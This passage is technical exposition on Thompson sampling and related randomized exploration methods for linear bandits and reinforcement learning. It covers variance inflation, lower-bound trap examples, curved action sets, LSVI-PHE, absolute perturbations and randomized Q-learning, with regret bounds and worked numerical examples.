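In each of $T$ rounds, the agent picks an action $x$ from a set in $d$ dimensions, and the reward is $x^\top\theta^*$ plus noise with standard deviation 1. The least-squares estimate $\hat\theta$, the matrix $\Lambda$ and the uncertainty $u(x)=\sqrt{x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x}$ are the same as in the previous section. Thompson sampling draws

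$$\tilde\theta=\hat\theta+\iota\,\Lambda^{-1/2}\eta,\qquad \eta\sim N(0,I),$$

and plays the best action for $\tilde\theta$. The number $\iota$ is the noise inflation. With $\iota=1$, a standard normal prior and Gaussian rewards, this is exact posterior sampling.

### Where the factor comes from

In standard units, the error of the estimate is $z=\Lambda^{1/2}(\theta^*-\hat\theta)$. Its $d$ entries are typically about 1 in size, so its length is about $\sqrt d$, and the usual confidence set allows errors of that length, up to logarithmic factors. The estimated value of an action $x$ can therefore be off by $\sqrt d\,u(x)$, but only if $z$ is parallel to $\Lambda^{-1/2}x$.

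The random vector $\eta$ is also about $\sqrt d$ long, but it points in a random direction, and its component along any direction fixed beforehand is a single standard normal draw. The noise in the estimated value of the best action $x^*$ therefore has standard deviation $u(x^*)$, but the error can be $\sqrt d$ times as large. With $d=25$, the noise has to exceed five standard deviations to offset an error that large, which has probability $\Phi(-5)$, or about 3 in 10 million. LinUCB, the optimistic algorithm for this problem, avoids this by searching the whole confidence set for the most favourable parameter vector.

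Setting $\iota=\sqrt d$ brings the probability of optimism back to $\Phi(-1)$, but it also increases the noise in every other direction. As in the analysis of OPT-RLSVI, the proof multiplies the full length of the noise vector, now about 25 standard units instead of 5, by the total uncertainty of the actions played, which is of order $\sqrt{dT}$. This gives a regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, compared with $d\sqrt T$ for LinUCB. Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal proved this rate for inflated Thompson sampling in 2013, and Abeille and Lazaric derived it again from their two conditions on the noise.

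If the error is unrelated to the best action $x^*$, it points in a random direction relative to $x^*$, so its component along $x^*$ is about one standard unit, no larger than the noise. This holds on average when the prior and noise model are correct, and uninflated Thompson sampling then has Bayesian regret of order $d\sqrt T$. The extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in the noise matters only if something aligns the error with the best action.

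### How the sampler gets stuck

In *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, Hamidi and Bayati (2020) constructed problems in which Thompson sampling without inflated posterior variance has regret that grows linearly for a time exponential in $d$.

Their starting point is an adversary who knows $\theta^*$. Suppose the entries of $\theta^*$ are standard normal, as the agent assumes, and the agent has observed each coordinate once. The error $E=\theta^*-\hat\theta$ then has independent entries of variance one half. From now on, the adversary offers only two actions. One is the zero vector, which always has an expected reward of 0. The other is

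$$A=\frac{2E-\hat\theta}{\sqrt d}.$$

The true value of $A$ is about $\sqrt d/2$, but the agent estimates it at about $-\sqrt d/2$. The sampled value of $A$ varies around this estimate with a standard deviation of only about 1.1. With $d=100$, the true value is 5, the estimate is $-5$, and the agent tries $A$ about once in 260,000 rounds. With $d=400$, it tries $A$ about once in $5\times10^{18}$ rounds.

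The agent learns nothing about $\theta^*$ by playing the zero vector. Neither $\hat\theta$ nor $\Lambda$ changes, so the next draw comes from the same distribution as the last. In the earlier two-action example, the agent also learned nothing after a low draw, but it still tried the uncertain action in 31% of rounds. Here the chance that a draw leads it to play anything other than the zero vector is exponentially small in $d$.

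The adversary is only a device for building intuition. In one of the formal examples, the action set never changes, and the only problem is that the agent has the wrong prior. There are $3d$ features, and the entries of $\theta^*$ have mean $\mu$, while the agent assumes mean 0. The three available actions are the zero vector and

$$A'=-\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}e_i,\qquad A=A'+\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=d+1}^{3d}e_i,$$

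where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Take $\mu=1$ and $d=400$. Then $A'$ is worth about $-20$ and $A$ about $+20$. The agent plays $A'$ in the first round with probability one quarter, and receives a reward of about $-20$. It lowers its estimate of $A'$ to about $-10$. Since $A$ contains the same first 400 coordinates, its estimate also falls to about $-10$. The standard deviation of the sampled value of $A$ is about 1.6, so the agent plays $A$ about once in 8 billion rounds. In almost all the others it plays the zero vector and loses 20.

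In the remaining example, the agent fails even though its data are less noisy than it assumes. The rewards have no noise, but the agent assumes noise of variance 1. It observes two coordinates of $\theta^*$ once each and shrinks both estimates to half the true values. It then chooses one of the two to observe again, and its estimate for that one moves from half to two thirds of the true value. The agent more often picks the larger coordinate, so the sum of the two estimates averages 0.054, although the true sum averages zero. Over many such pairs, the total bias grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the random fluctuations grow only as the square root of that number. A good action that points against the accumulated bias then looks bad. The bias per pair is so small that it takes about 9,000 pairs, or 18,000 features, for the agent's chance of playing a good action worth $\sqrt2$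 to fall to around one in a million.

A worst-case regret bound would also bound these averages over a prior, so the uninflated algorithm cannot have a worst-case bound of order $d\sqrt T$ that holds for all action sets. Optimistic algorithms do not fail on these examples, because their confidence sets do not depend on the prior being right.

### When a small inflation is enough

Hamidi and Bayati also give conditions under which the inflation can be nearly constant. One is that, for any fixed direction, the component of the best action along that direction is almost always at most $\nu/\sqrt d$ of the action's length, where $\nu$ is a constant. The best action then rarely lines up with the error.

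This is not sufficient if the agent is far more uncertain in one direction than in the others. The paper measures this with the *thinness* of the confidence set,

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{\text{largest eigenvalue of }\Lambda^{-1}}{\text{average eigenvalue of }\Lambda^{-1}}},$$

which lies between 1 and $\sqrt d$. With 25 features, $\psi$ is 1 if the agent is equally uncertain in every direction, and about 4.5 if one direction has variance 1 and the other 24 have variance 0.01. The length of the error depends on the largest eigenvalue, but the noise in the value of a randomly oriented action depends on the average one. In a thin set, the noise is therefore too small compared with the error.

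Now suppose that $\psi\le\Psi$, and that the uncertainty about the best action is at least $\omega$ times what the average eigenvalue would suggest. The error in its value is then at most

$$\frac{\nu\Psi}{\omega}\cdot\frac{\rho}{\sqrt d}\;u(x^*),$$

where $\rho$, the radius of the confidence set, is itself of order $\sqrt d$. The two factors of $\sqrt d$ cancel. An inflation of $\iota=\nu\Psi\rho/(\omega\sqrt d)$ gives optimism with probability at least $\Phi(-1)$, and it doesn't grow with $d$ except through logarithms.

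The thinness $\psi$ depends on the agent's own choices, so nobody can guarantee in advance that it will stay small. But the agent can compute $\psi$ in every round and switch to full inflation whenever it is too large. Hamidi and Bayati tested this rule with 50 features and 100 new random actions per round. They set the inflation to 5 when $\psi\le2$ and otherwise to the full radius, which was more than 11. The thinness stayed close to 1 in later rounds, and the regret was much closer to the uninflated algorithm's than to the fully inflated one's.

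The condition on the best action suits problems where the action set changes at random, such as choosing an advertisement for each new visitor. It fails in any fixed environment with a fixed action set, because the best action is then the same vector in every round and always points in the same direction.

### Curved action sets

The agent needs no inflation for some fixed action sets. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025) proved in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* that unmodified Thompson sampling has regret of order $d\sqrt T\log T$ when the action set is smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means that its boundary curves everywhere and has no corners.

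The unit ball is the simplest case. The best action for $\tilde\theta$ is $\tilde\theta/\|\tilde\theta\|$, so any change in the direction of the draw changes the action. Consider the direction the agent has explored least, and let $\lambda$ be the corresponding eigenvalue of $\Lambda$. The draws vary in this direction with variance $1/\lambda$. If $\theta^*$ has length 1, the squared component of the action in this direction is on average at least about $1/\lambda$, and playing the action adds that amount to $\lambda$. So

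$$\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_t\approx\frac{1}{\lambda_t},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \lambda_t\approx\sqrt{2t}.$$

After 10,000 rounds, even the least explored direction has an eigenvalue of about 140. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the draws were optimistic. A draw that is too low still points in a slightly different direction from the estimate, and the resulting action gathers information in that direction.

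Growth of order $\sqrt t$ would be too slow under the bound that Abeille and Lazaric gave in 2017. They bounded the pessimism term by the confidence radius divided by $\sqrt\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the same eigenvalue, so regret of order $\sqrt T$ would require $\lambda$ to grow in proportion to $t$. An agent that explored that much in every direction would have linear regret, so they concluded that it should estimate only the components that matter for the reward.

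Curvature changes this calculation because small mistakes cost very little. On the sphere, as Güçlü, Bose and Birge (2026), in *A Unified Optimism-Agnostic Framework for Linear Bandits over Spherical Action Sets*, point out, the regret of an action $x$ is exactly

$$\frac{\|\theta^*\|}{2}\,\|x-x^*\|^2 .$$

The loss is proportional to the squared distance from the best action. The squared error of the estimate is at most of order $d/\lambda$, up to logarithms, so the regret of round $t$ is of order $d/\sqrt t$. Adding this up over $T$ rounds gives total regret of order $d\sqrt T$.

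The proof by Abeille and colleagues still uses optimism in some rounds. It sorts the rounds by the probability, given the history, that the draw is optimistic. If this probability is above a threshold, which is $1/48$ for Gaussian noise, the usual conversion to prediction errors applies up to a constant. Otherwise, the proof uses the growth of $\Lambda$. Güçlü and colleagues' argument for spheres does not use optimism. It splits each round's regret into a part due to the imprecise estimate and a part due to deviating from the action that currently looks best, and bounds both through the growth of information. The argument covers versions of both Thompson sampling and UCB.

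The same mechanism works without randomness. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, replaced LinUCB's confidence radius $\beta$ by an arbitrary fixed $\alpha>0$. On curved action sets the regret is of order

$$\frac{M}{m}\cdot\frac{\alpha^2+\beta^2}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{dT},$$

where $M/m$ measures how unevenly the boundary curves and equals 1 for a ball. The bound holds even if $\alpha$ is too small for the algorithm to be optimistic. In simulations on a ball with 10 features, the best of six radii was $\beta/4$. The confidence set then missed the true parameter in about three quarters of rounds, but the regret was about 40% lower than with the valid radius.

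### Corners and traps

These results do not contradict the exponential lower bound, because the action sets differ. In the set $\{0,A',A\}$, a small change in $\tilde\theta$ usually leaves the chosen action at zero and so does not affect the data. On a ball, every change in the direction of $\tilde\theta$ changes the action. The ball contains the zero vector, but the agent never plays it, because an action on the boundary always looks better. Abeille and colleagues describe the uninformative action as a trap arm and the sets in the lower bound as the polar opposite of their own.

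Their bound also gets worse as a curved set approaches one with corners. For balls defined by the $\ell_q$ norm, the factor $M/m$ is $1/(q-1)$ when $q$ is below 2 and $q-1$ when it is above 2. The factor grows to infinity as $q$ approaches 1 and the ball approaches a diamond, and also as $q$ increases and the ball approaches a cube.

An agent that explores deterministically can get stuck at a corner of the action set, even in two dimensions. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use a diamond-shaped action set with corners at $\pm e_1$ and $\pm\tfrac12e_2$, and $\theta^*=(\tfrac14,1)$. The best action is $\tfrac12e_2$, worth 0.5, while $e_1$ is worth 0.25. When its radius is at most $3/16$ and the reward noise is $1/8$, LinUCB plays only $\pm e_1$ in about half of all runs. In those runs it never learns the second coordinate of $\theta^*$ and loses at least 0.25 per round.

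An agent that added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $3/16$ in the unexplored direction would not stay stuck on $e_1$ for long. After learning that $e_1$ is worth 0.25, it would need a draw above 0.5 in absolute value for the second coordinate to switch, which happens about once in 130 rounds. Random exploration can therefore get an agent unstuck in low dimensions even when the noise is small. The exponential wait in Hamidi and Bayati's examples comes from errors in hundreds of coordinates that all point the same way.

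A curved action set is sufficient for avoiding inflation, but not necessary, even in high dimensions. The standard $K$-armed bandit is a linear bandit with $d=K$ whose actions are the coordinate vectors, so its action set has corners. Thompson sampling still needs no inflation there, and its worst-case regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The agent estimates each action's mean only from that action's rewards, so errors in the other $K-1$ means do not affect it. The error in the estimated value of the best action is therefore about one standard deviation, whatever $K$ is.

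### What inflation costs

Hamidi and Bayati describe the $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ bound as the best possible for Thompson sampling. Their examples show that some action sets require the inflation, but not that the inflated algorithm's regret must scale as $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$.

Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026) give such a lower bound in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*. They interpret inflation as *tempering*, which means raising the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power $\alpha$ below 1. With Gaussian rewards, each observation then counts as only a fraction $\alpha$ of an observation. Once there are enough data to outweigh the prior, the posterior variance is larger by a factor of $1/\alpha$, so $\alpha=1/d$ corresponds to $\iota=\sqrt d$. The inflated algorithm can therefore be read as a Bayesian agent that trusts its data less than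 it should. This interpretation also lets the analysis cover non-Gaussian rewards and priors.

With $\alpha=1/d$, the expected regret is at most of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T\log T$. For a fixed $\alpha$, the upper bound grows exponentially with $d$ because optimism becomes rare as $d$ grows.

The lower bound uses the cube $[-1,1]^d$ as the action set, with every entry of $\theta^*$ equal to $+\mu$ or $-\mu$. The best action matches the sign of each entry, and every wrong sign adds $2\mu$ to that round's regret. At the end of the run, a tempered agent with $\alpha=1/d$ behaves as if it had observed each entry only $T/d$ times, so its draws for that entry have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d/T}$. If $\mu$ is also $\sqrt{d/T}$, the agent gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong even in the last round, and the total regret is of order $d\mu T=d^{3/2}\sqrt T$.

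The general bound contains the factor $\Phi(-c\sqrt{\alpha d})$, where $c$ is the constant in $\mu=c\sqrt{d/T}$. With 25 features, a million rounds and $c=1$, the lower bound on regret is about 9,400 when $\alpha=1/25$ and less than 0.01 when $\alpha=1$. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that this class of posterior-sampling algorithms cannot avoid the $d^{3/2}$. That is correct for algorithms with $\alpha$ of order $1/d$ or smaller, but the bound is practically zero for the uninflated algorithm. The bound therefore measures how much regret inflation causes on the cube, but does not settle whether the cube requires inflation.

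### Telling the cases apart

Constant-probability optimism is sufficient for low regret, since the $1/p$ conversion works wherever it holds, but the ball example shows that it is not necessary. To judge whether a particular problem needs extra noise, one can ask what the agent learns in rounds when its draw is too low. If those rounds provide data on the actions it undervalues, ordinary noise can be enough. Otherwise, the agent depends on a high draw, and the noise has to be large enough to produce one reasonably often.

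| Problem | Is uninflated noise enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Curved action set, such as a ball or ellipsoid | Yes | Every draw changes the action, so every direction receives data |
| Separate actions with no shared features | Yes | Errors in other actions cannot distort the best one |
| Action sets redrawn at random, evenly spread uncertainty | Nearly; a constant factor is enough | The error rarely lines up with the best action |
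| Shared features and an uninformative action that can look best | Not in general | The agent can stay on that action for a time exponential in $d$ |
| Other fixed sets with corners or flat faces | Not known | Neither the curvature proofs nor the trap examples apply |

Abeille and colleagues list the exact boundary as an open problem. In practice, the fourth row is the case to look for. A common example is a "do nothing" option with a known payoff, because choosing it reveals nothing about the alternatives. A prior that could be wrong in the same direction for many features increases the danger, as in the example with mean $\mu$. When the designer cannot rule out such a trap, the safe choices are full inflation, an optimistic algorithm, or noise that favours high values, as in *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations* (2026).

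Inflation can also be useful for reasons unrelated to regret. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, study multi-armed bandits whose data an analyst will later use to compute confidence intervals. If several actions tie for best, ordinary Thompson sampling can divide its trials among them unpredictably, and the standard intervals may be invalid. Multiplying the noise variance by a factor that grows with $T$, however slowly, makes the agent divide its trials almost equally among the best actions, which makes the intervals valid again. However, the agent also tries each inferior action more often, by roughly the same factor.

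The curved-set results do not carry over directly to RLSVI. If an agent knew the transition probabilities, choosing a policy would amount to choosing a vector of visit probabilities, one for each step, state and action, and the policy's expected reward would be linear in that vector. But the set of these vectors has flat faces, with the deterministic policies at its corners. An agent's actions in a Markov decision process can also keep it from learning about other states, as in the chain example from the start, where an agent that goes left learns nothing about the far right end. Abeille and colleagues expect their techniques to extend to other structured problems, but results for the linear bandit do not settle Russo's conjecture that a better analysis could remove the extra factors of $\sqrt S$ from RLSVI's bound.

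## Drawing several samples or folding the noise

Even if the designer cannot rule out a trap, the agent can still explore with random draws. It can take the highest of several draws, or it can use the absolute value of the noise, which folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. The estimate is almost certain to be optimistic with enough draws, and is optimistic on average with folded noise. In both cases, the proof no longer needs a factor of $1/p$.

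### The best of several draws

If each draw is optimistic with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the probability that none of $M$ draws is optimistic is $(1-p)^M$. At $p=0.159$, this is 18% for ten draws and less than 1% for 27. The calculation is the same as for the streak of 27 pessimistic episodes, except that the agent now makes all 27 draws before a single episode.

The amount of noise needed depends on where the agent takes the maximum over its samples. It could plan $M$ times, with separate noise each time, and play the policy with the highest value at the starting state. Each plan then has to be optimistic on its own, so the noise still needs the factor $\sqrt{HS}$ from Russo's proof. Alternatively, it could take the maximum separately for every step, state and action while planning backwards. Each entry then has to cover only its own error $b_k$, so noise with standard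 deviation $b_k$ is enough, and UCBVI's induction applies again.

The second method needs more draws because no entry may fail during the whole run. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, a million episodes and an allowed failure probability of 0.1, it needs 124 draws per entry. The highest of 124 standard normal draws averages about 2.6, so the estimates rise by about $2.6\,b_k$. Tabular RLSVI adds noise with a standard deviation of $10\,b_k$ in the same example.

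The maximum overestimates more than a bonus does. In the earlier example, a known action is worth 0.9 and the agent estimates an uncertain one at 0.8, with noise of standard deviation 0.2. The last two columns show the average regret per round for this example if the uncertain action is really worth 1, and if it is really worth 0.8.

| Rule | Mean estimate of uncertain action | Chance of playing it | Regret if worth 1 | Regret if worth 0.8 |
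|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.069 | 0.031 |
| One folded draw, scaled up by 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Bonus of 0.2 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Best of 27 draws | 1.20 | nearly 1 | below 0.00001 | 0.1 |

If the uncertain action is the worse one, the agent with a bonus gives it up once it has about four times as much data on it as it started with. The agent that uses the best of 27 draws needs about 16 times as much, because its typical estimate starts 0.4 above the data instead of 0.2. Smaller noise reduces this excess but requires more draws. With half the noise, the agent needs 201 draws to keep the failure probability below 1%, and the average excess falls from 0.4 to about 0.27.

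If the agent can count its visits, an exploration bonus takes less computation than drawing several samples or folding the noise. Taking the maximum of several samples is useful when the agent can fit a value function but has no practical way to compute how uncertain the fit is.

### LSVI-PHE

Ishfaq, Cui and colleagues (2021) designed an algorithm for this situation, LSVI-PHE, in *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*. PHE stands for perturbed-history exploration, which means adding noise to past rewards and refitting. *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2019) had applied the idea to one-step problems with a finite set of actions and proved regret of order $d\sqrt n$ over $n$ rounds. Its proof needs to control the noise only in the directions of those actions, so the bound includes a factor of the square root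 of the logarithm of their number instead of $\sqrt d$.

At each step, working backwards, LSVI-PHE does the following.

1. Form the usual regression targets.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every target, and similar noise to the regularisation term, which plays the role of RLSVI's random prior.
3. Fit a value function to the noisy targets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $M$ fits.
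5. Take the highest of the $M$ estimates for each state and action, and cap it at $H-h+1$.

The capped maximum supplies the next-state values for all $M$ regressions at the previous step, so the agent does not compute $M$ separate plans. The cap is harmless here, unlike in RLSVI, because every entry is optimistic on its own.

With linear features, each fit equals the unperturbed estimate plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma u_h(\phi)$. Ishfaq and colleagues bound the regression error by $m\,u_h(\phi)$, with $m$ of order $H\sqrt d$, and set $\sigma=2m$. The noise in a single draw then exceeds twice the error bound with probability $\Phi(-1)$. The factor of two allows for infinitely many states, because the proof checks optimism on a fine grid of directions and uses the extra margin to cover the directions in between. The logarithm of the number of grid points is of order $d$,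 so the number of draws $M$ must also be of order $d$. For 20 features and a failure probability of 0.1, the theorem's formula gives 521 draws per step.

The regret bound is $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, the same as LSVI-UCB's and smaller than OPT-RLSVI's by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$. The $\sqrt H$ in that factor comes from taking the maximum at every step.

**A gap in the covering argument.** The $\sqrt d$ is less secure. As for OPT-RLSVI, the proof has to bound the error for every value function the algorithm could produce. The covering lemma counts functions described by one vector of $d$ weights. But LSVI-PHE's value function is the highest of $M$ linear functions and takes $Md$ numbers to describe. With $M$ of order $d$, the simplest repair raises $m$ from $H\sqrt d$ to $Hd$, and the regret bound becomes

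$$d^2H^{3/2}\sqrt T.$$

This is worse than LSVI-UCB by a factor of $\sqrt d$, but better than OPT-RLSVI by a factor of $\sqrt H$. If the number of states is finite, the designer can check optimism state by state instead of on a grid. The agent then needs about $5.8\ln(SAT/\delta)$ draws, where $\delta$ is the failure probability. The repair adds only a logarithmic factor.

Drawing several samples takes more computation, because the agent solves $M$ regressions at each step instead of one. If it perturbs each record separately, then at episode 1,000, with 10 steps and 521 regressions, it draws about 5.2 million random numbers for one episode. With linear features it can instead draw 521 vectors of 20 numbers per step and get estimates with the same distribution. But finding the best action takes only $M$ linear maximisations, whereas LSVI-UCB has to maximise a linear function plus the square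 root of a quadratic one, which is hard when the set of actions is large.

### Beyond linear functions

LSVI-PHE also works with other classes of functions, and its regret bound then depends on the eluder dimension of the class. This is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each input is independent of the earlier ones, meaning that two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier inputs and still differ noticeably on the new one. The eluder dimension limits how often the agent's predictions can be noticeably wrong on new data. For linear functions of $d$ features, it is of order $d$ up to logarithmic factors.

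If $d_E$ is the eluder dimension and $\mathcal N$ is the number of functions in a fine grid over the class, the bound is of order

$$\sqrt{d_E\,(H+\sigma)^2\ln\mathcal N\cdot HT}.$$

For linear functions, $d_E$ and $\ln\mathcal N$ are both of order $d$ and $\sigma$ is of order $H\sqrt d$, which gives $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ again.

The bound relies on two demanding assumptions. The first is that the function class contains the Bellman update of every function with values between 0 and $H$. The second, anti-concentration, is that for some noise level, at every input, the noisy fit has at least a fixed probability of exceeding the noise-free one by the full width of the confidence set. Ishfaq and colleagues verify anti-concentration for linear functions but assume it in general, so the hardest step of the optimism argument remains unproven for neural networks. The number of draws in the general theorem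 depends on the logarithm of the number of states, so the theorem does not cover continuous state spaces without a grid argument like the one used in the linear case.

### What LSVI-PHE achieved in experiments

The tests used environments where epsilon-greedy does badly. In RiverSwim, an agent has to swim against a current along a chain of states to reach the largest reward. With 12 states and 40 steps per episode, the best-tuned LSVI-PHE did about as well as the best-tuned LSVI-UCB, averaged over 10 runs. The two were also similar on a $10\times10$ version of the deep-sea problem, averaged over 5 runs. In both environments, Ishfaq and colleagues tuned the size of the noise and the bonus because the theoretical values made exploration too cautious and learning slow. The best noise variance was 0.2 in RiverSwim and 0.00005 in the deep-sea problem, so a variance that works in one environment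 can be thousands of times too large or too small in another.

With the noise variance fixed at 0.0005 in the deep-sea problem, performance improved as $M$ increased. A third test used a neural network on a version of MountainCar, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill and is rewarded only at the top. With eight fits, LSVI-PHE was competitive with a standard deep Q-network and two other randomised methods over 5 runs. Ishfaq and colleagues conclude that $M$ can be smaller than order $d$ in practice. However, they tuned the noise along with $M$, and a smaller $M$ with larger noise can give the same probability of optimism.

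### Folding the noise

Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári, in *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations*, obtain optimism from one draw by removing the sign of the noise. Their algorithm, Absolute Thompson Sampling, plays the action that maximises

$$x^\top\hat\theta+\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\rho\,\big|x^\top\Lambda^{-1/2}\eta\big|,\qquad \eta\sim N(0,I),$$

where $\rho$ is the radius of the confidence set. For a fixed action, $x^\top\Lambda^{-1/2}\eta$ is a standard normal variable $z$ times the uncertainty $u(x)$. Since $\mathbb E|z|=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, the factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$ makes the random term equal on average to $\rho\,u(x)$, the bonus in LinUCB.

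The optimism proof takes a few lines. Let $x_{\text{UCB}}$ be the action LinUCB would play. It depends only on the history, so the random term at $x_{\text{UCB}}$ averages exactly $\rho\,u(x_{\text{UCB}})$. Absolute Thompson Sampling maximises its objective for every draw, so its maximum is at least the objective at $x_{\text{UCB}}$. If the confidence set contains $\theta^*$, then

$$\mathbb E_\eta\big[\text{maximum}\big]\;\ge\;x_{\text{UCB}}^\top\hat\theta+\rho\,u(x_{\text{UCB}})\;\ge\;x^{*\top}\hat\theta+\rho\,u(x^*)\;\ge\;x^{*\top}\theta^*.$$

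The average pessimism term is therefore at most zero in every fixed environment, whereas posterior sampling guarantees this only on average over a prior. The proof does not depend on how often a draw is optimistic, so no factor $1/p$ appears. Kitamura and colleagues call this property optimism in expectation. Hamidi and Bayati use the same phrase for a weaker condition on squared distances.

Individual draws can still be too low. With the worst error the confidence set allows, the estimate for the best action reaches its true value only when $|z|\ge0.80$, which happens in about 42% of rounds. But the folded noise never lowers an action's estimate below the value estimated from the data.

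The rate does not improve, because the agent still picks its action after seeing $\eta$. The proof allows for this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\mathbb E\big|x_t^\top\Lambda^{-1/2}\eta\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E[u(x_t)^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\|\eta\|^2}=\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\mathbb E[u(x_t)^2]}.$$

The radius $\rho$ contributes a factor of $\sqrt d$, this inequality contributes another, and the total uncertainty over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{dT}$. Multiplying these gives regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ with high probability, as for inflated Thompson sampling.

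Folding adds little computation. The absolute value is the larger of the term and its negative, so the agent solves the usual linear maximisation once with $\eta$ and once with $-\eta$, and keeps the better action.

Kitamura and colleagues treat only bandits, but the same inequality works in the first half of Russo's proof. Suppose the agent adds $\sqrt{\pi/2}\;b_k|z|$ to each mean reward, with an independent $z$ for each entry. If the true optimal policy is followed in the estimated model, the expected total noise along its path equals the sum of the $b_k$, which is the most the errors can subtract. Planning can only raise the estimated value, so that value is optimistic on average. The factor $\sqrt{HS}$ is unnecessary because folded draws cannot cancel. A full regret bound would still need clipping and control of the transition error.

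### Ensembles of folded draws

Ensemble Absolute Thompson Sampling tries to reduce the extra $\sqrt d$ by using the largest of $N$ folded draws, divided by $\sqrt{2\ln N}$:

$$x^\top\hat\theta+\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2\ln N}}\max_{i\le N}\big|x^\top\Lambda^{-1/2}\eta_i\big|.$$

The largest of $N$ standard normal draws is close to $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ when $N$ is large. As $N$ grows, the objective therefore converges to LinUCB's, whose regret is of order $d\sqrt T$. The agent solves $2N$ linear maximisations per round.

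No one has proved a regret bound of that order for a finite $N$, and the limit may be far away. With $d=N=20$, the random term in a fixed direction averages about 0.88 times LinUCB's bonus. In the direction that favours one particular draw $\eta_i$, it is about $\sqrt{20}/\sqrt{2\ln20}\approx1.8$ times the bonus, because $\eta_i$ has length about $\sqrt{20}$. This overshoot cannot disappear until $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ reaches $\sqrt d$, which takes at least $e^{d/2}$ draws, or about 22,000 for 20 features and 3.3 million for 30. A much smaller ensemble could still be enough, because a good regret bound might not need the objective to be accurate in every direction.

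The experiments used $N=d$. On the unit sphere, with 15 to 24 features and 250,000 rounds, the ensemble's regret grew roughly in proportion to $d$. It was similar to that of uninflated Thompson sampling but well above LinUCB's. The ensemble's regret was also roughly proportional to $d$ on the corners of a cube, with up to 30 features. A cube with 30 features has about a billion corners, so LinUCB's exact maximisation takes a lot of computation, whereas each linear maximisation only has to match 30 signs.

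These results are encouraging but cannot establish how fast regret grows with $d$. From 15 to 24 features, regret proportional to $d^{3/2}$ would grow by a factor only 26% larger than regret proportional to $d$. Kitamura and colleagues also report that ordinary and absolute Thompson sampling had not reached their long-run behaviour on the cube after 500,000 rounds.

With a single draw, Absolute Thompson Sampling had higher regret than ordinary inflated Thompson sampling by a roughly constant factor in all three environments. Dropping the 1.25 that the proof requires made its regret about as low as ordinary inflated Thompson sampling's, or slightly lower. In the third environment, a shortest-path problem on a graph with two lanes, the uninflated versions of both methods did best by a wide margin, but their regret grew at close to $d^{3/2}$.

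### Sampling several transition models

An agent that samples environments instead of value functions can also take the best of several draws. *OPSRL-SSP* (Xu, Wei and Chen, 2026) applies this to stochastic shortest paths, where the agent incurs a cost at every step until it reaches a goal and episodes have no fixed length. Before each plan, the agent draws several candidates for the next-state probabilities of every state and action. At each planning step, it uses the candidate with the lowest predicted cost.

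The draws come from a Dirichlet distribution, so the Gaussian calculation doesn't apply directly. Xu and colleagues make two changes to the distribution.

- They add an imaginary next state with a cost of $-2B$, where $B$ is an upper limit on the optimal policy's expected cost. Every draw gives this state some probability, which pulls the predicted cost down.
- They divide all the counts by a factor $\kappa$, which widens the distribution without moving its average.

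A lower bound on Dirichlet tails then gives a probability of optimism of at least

$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\Big(-\sqrt{2\beta^\star/\kappa}\Big),$$

where $\beta^\star$ is a logarithmic limit on how far the data can mislead the agent. With $\kappa=2\beta^\star$, this is $\tfrac12\Phi(-1)\approx0.079$ per draw. The inflation is logarithmic but large in practice. With 10 states, 2 actions, a failure probability of 0.1 and 100 visits to an action, $\kappa$ is about 60, so those 100 visits count as fewer than two.

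The number of candidates has to grow with the logarithm of time because the run has no fixed length. After a million steps, the same example requires 443 candidates for each state and action, so each planning sweep takes 443 times as much computation as it would with one candidate. The agent replans only when some visit count has more than doubled or when enough episodes have passed.

The regret over $K$ episodes is of order $B\sqrt{SAK}+BS^2A$, and the leading term matches the lower bound. The earlier single-draw method, PSRL-SSP, has a bound larger by a factor of $\sqrt S$. With several draws, every state and action has an optimistic candidate, so the proof resembles UCBVI's. In simulations over 5,000 episodes, however, the new algorithm was only competitive with PSRL-SSP, and its regret was not clearly lower.

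### Random learning rates

Q-learning stores neither a model nor past data. After each step it moves an estimate part of the way towards a new target, and the learning rate $w$ sets how far:

$$Q\leftarrow(1-w)\,Q+w\,(r+V_{\text{next}}).$$

RandomizedQ, from *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (Wang, Xu and Chi, 2026), draws its learning rate $w$ from a Beta distribution, which takes values between 0 and 1, and adds no noise to the rewards. All estimates start above the largest possible value. A run of small learning rates keeps more of that high starting value, so the estimate is sometimes optimistic. The agent maintains $J$ copies of the estimate, each with different random rates, and uses the highest. $J$ grows only logarithmically.

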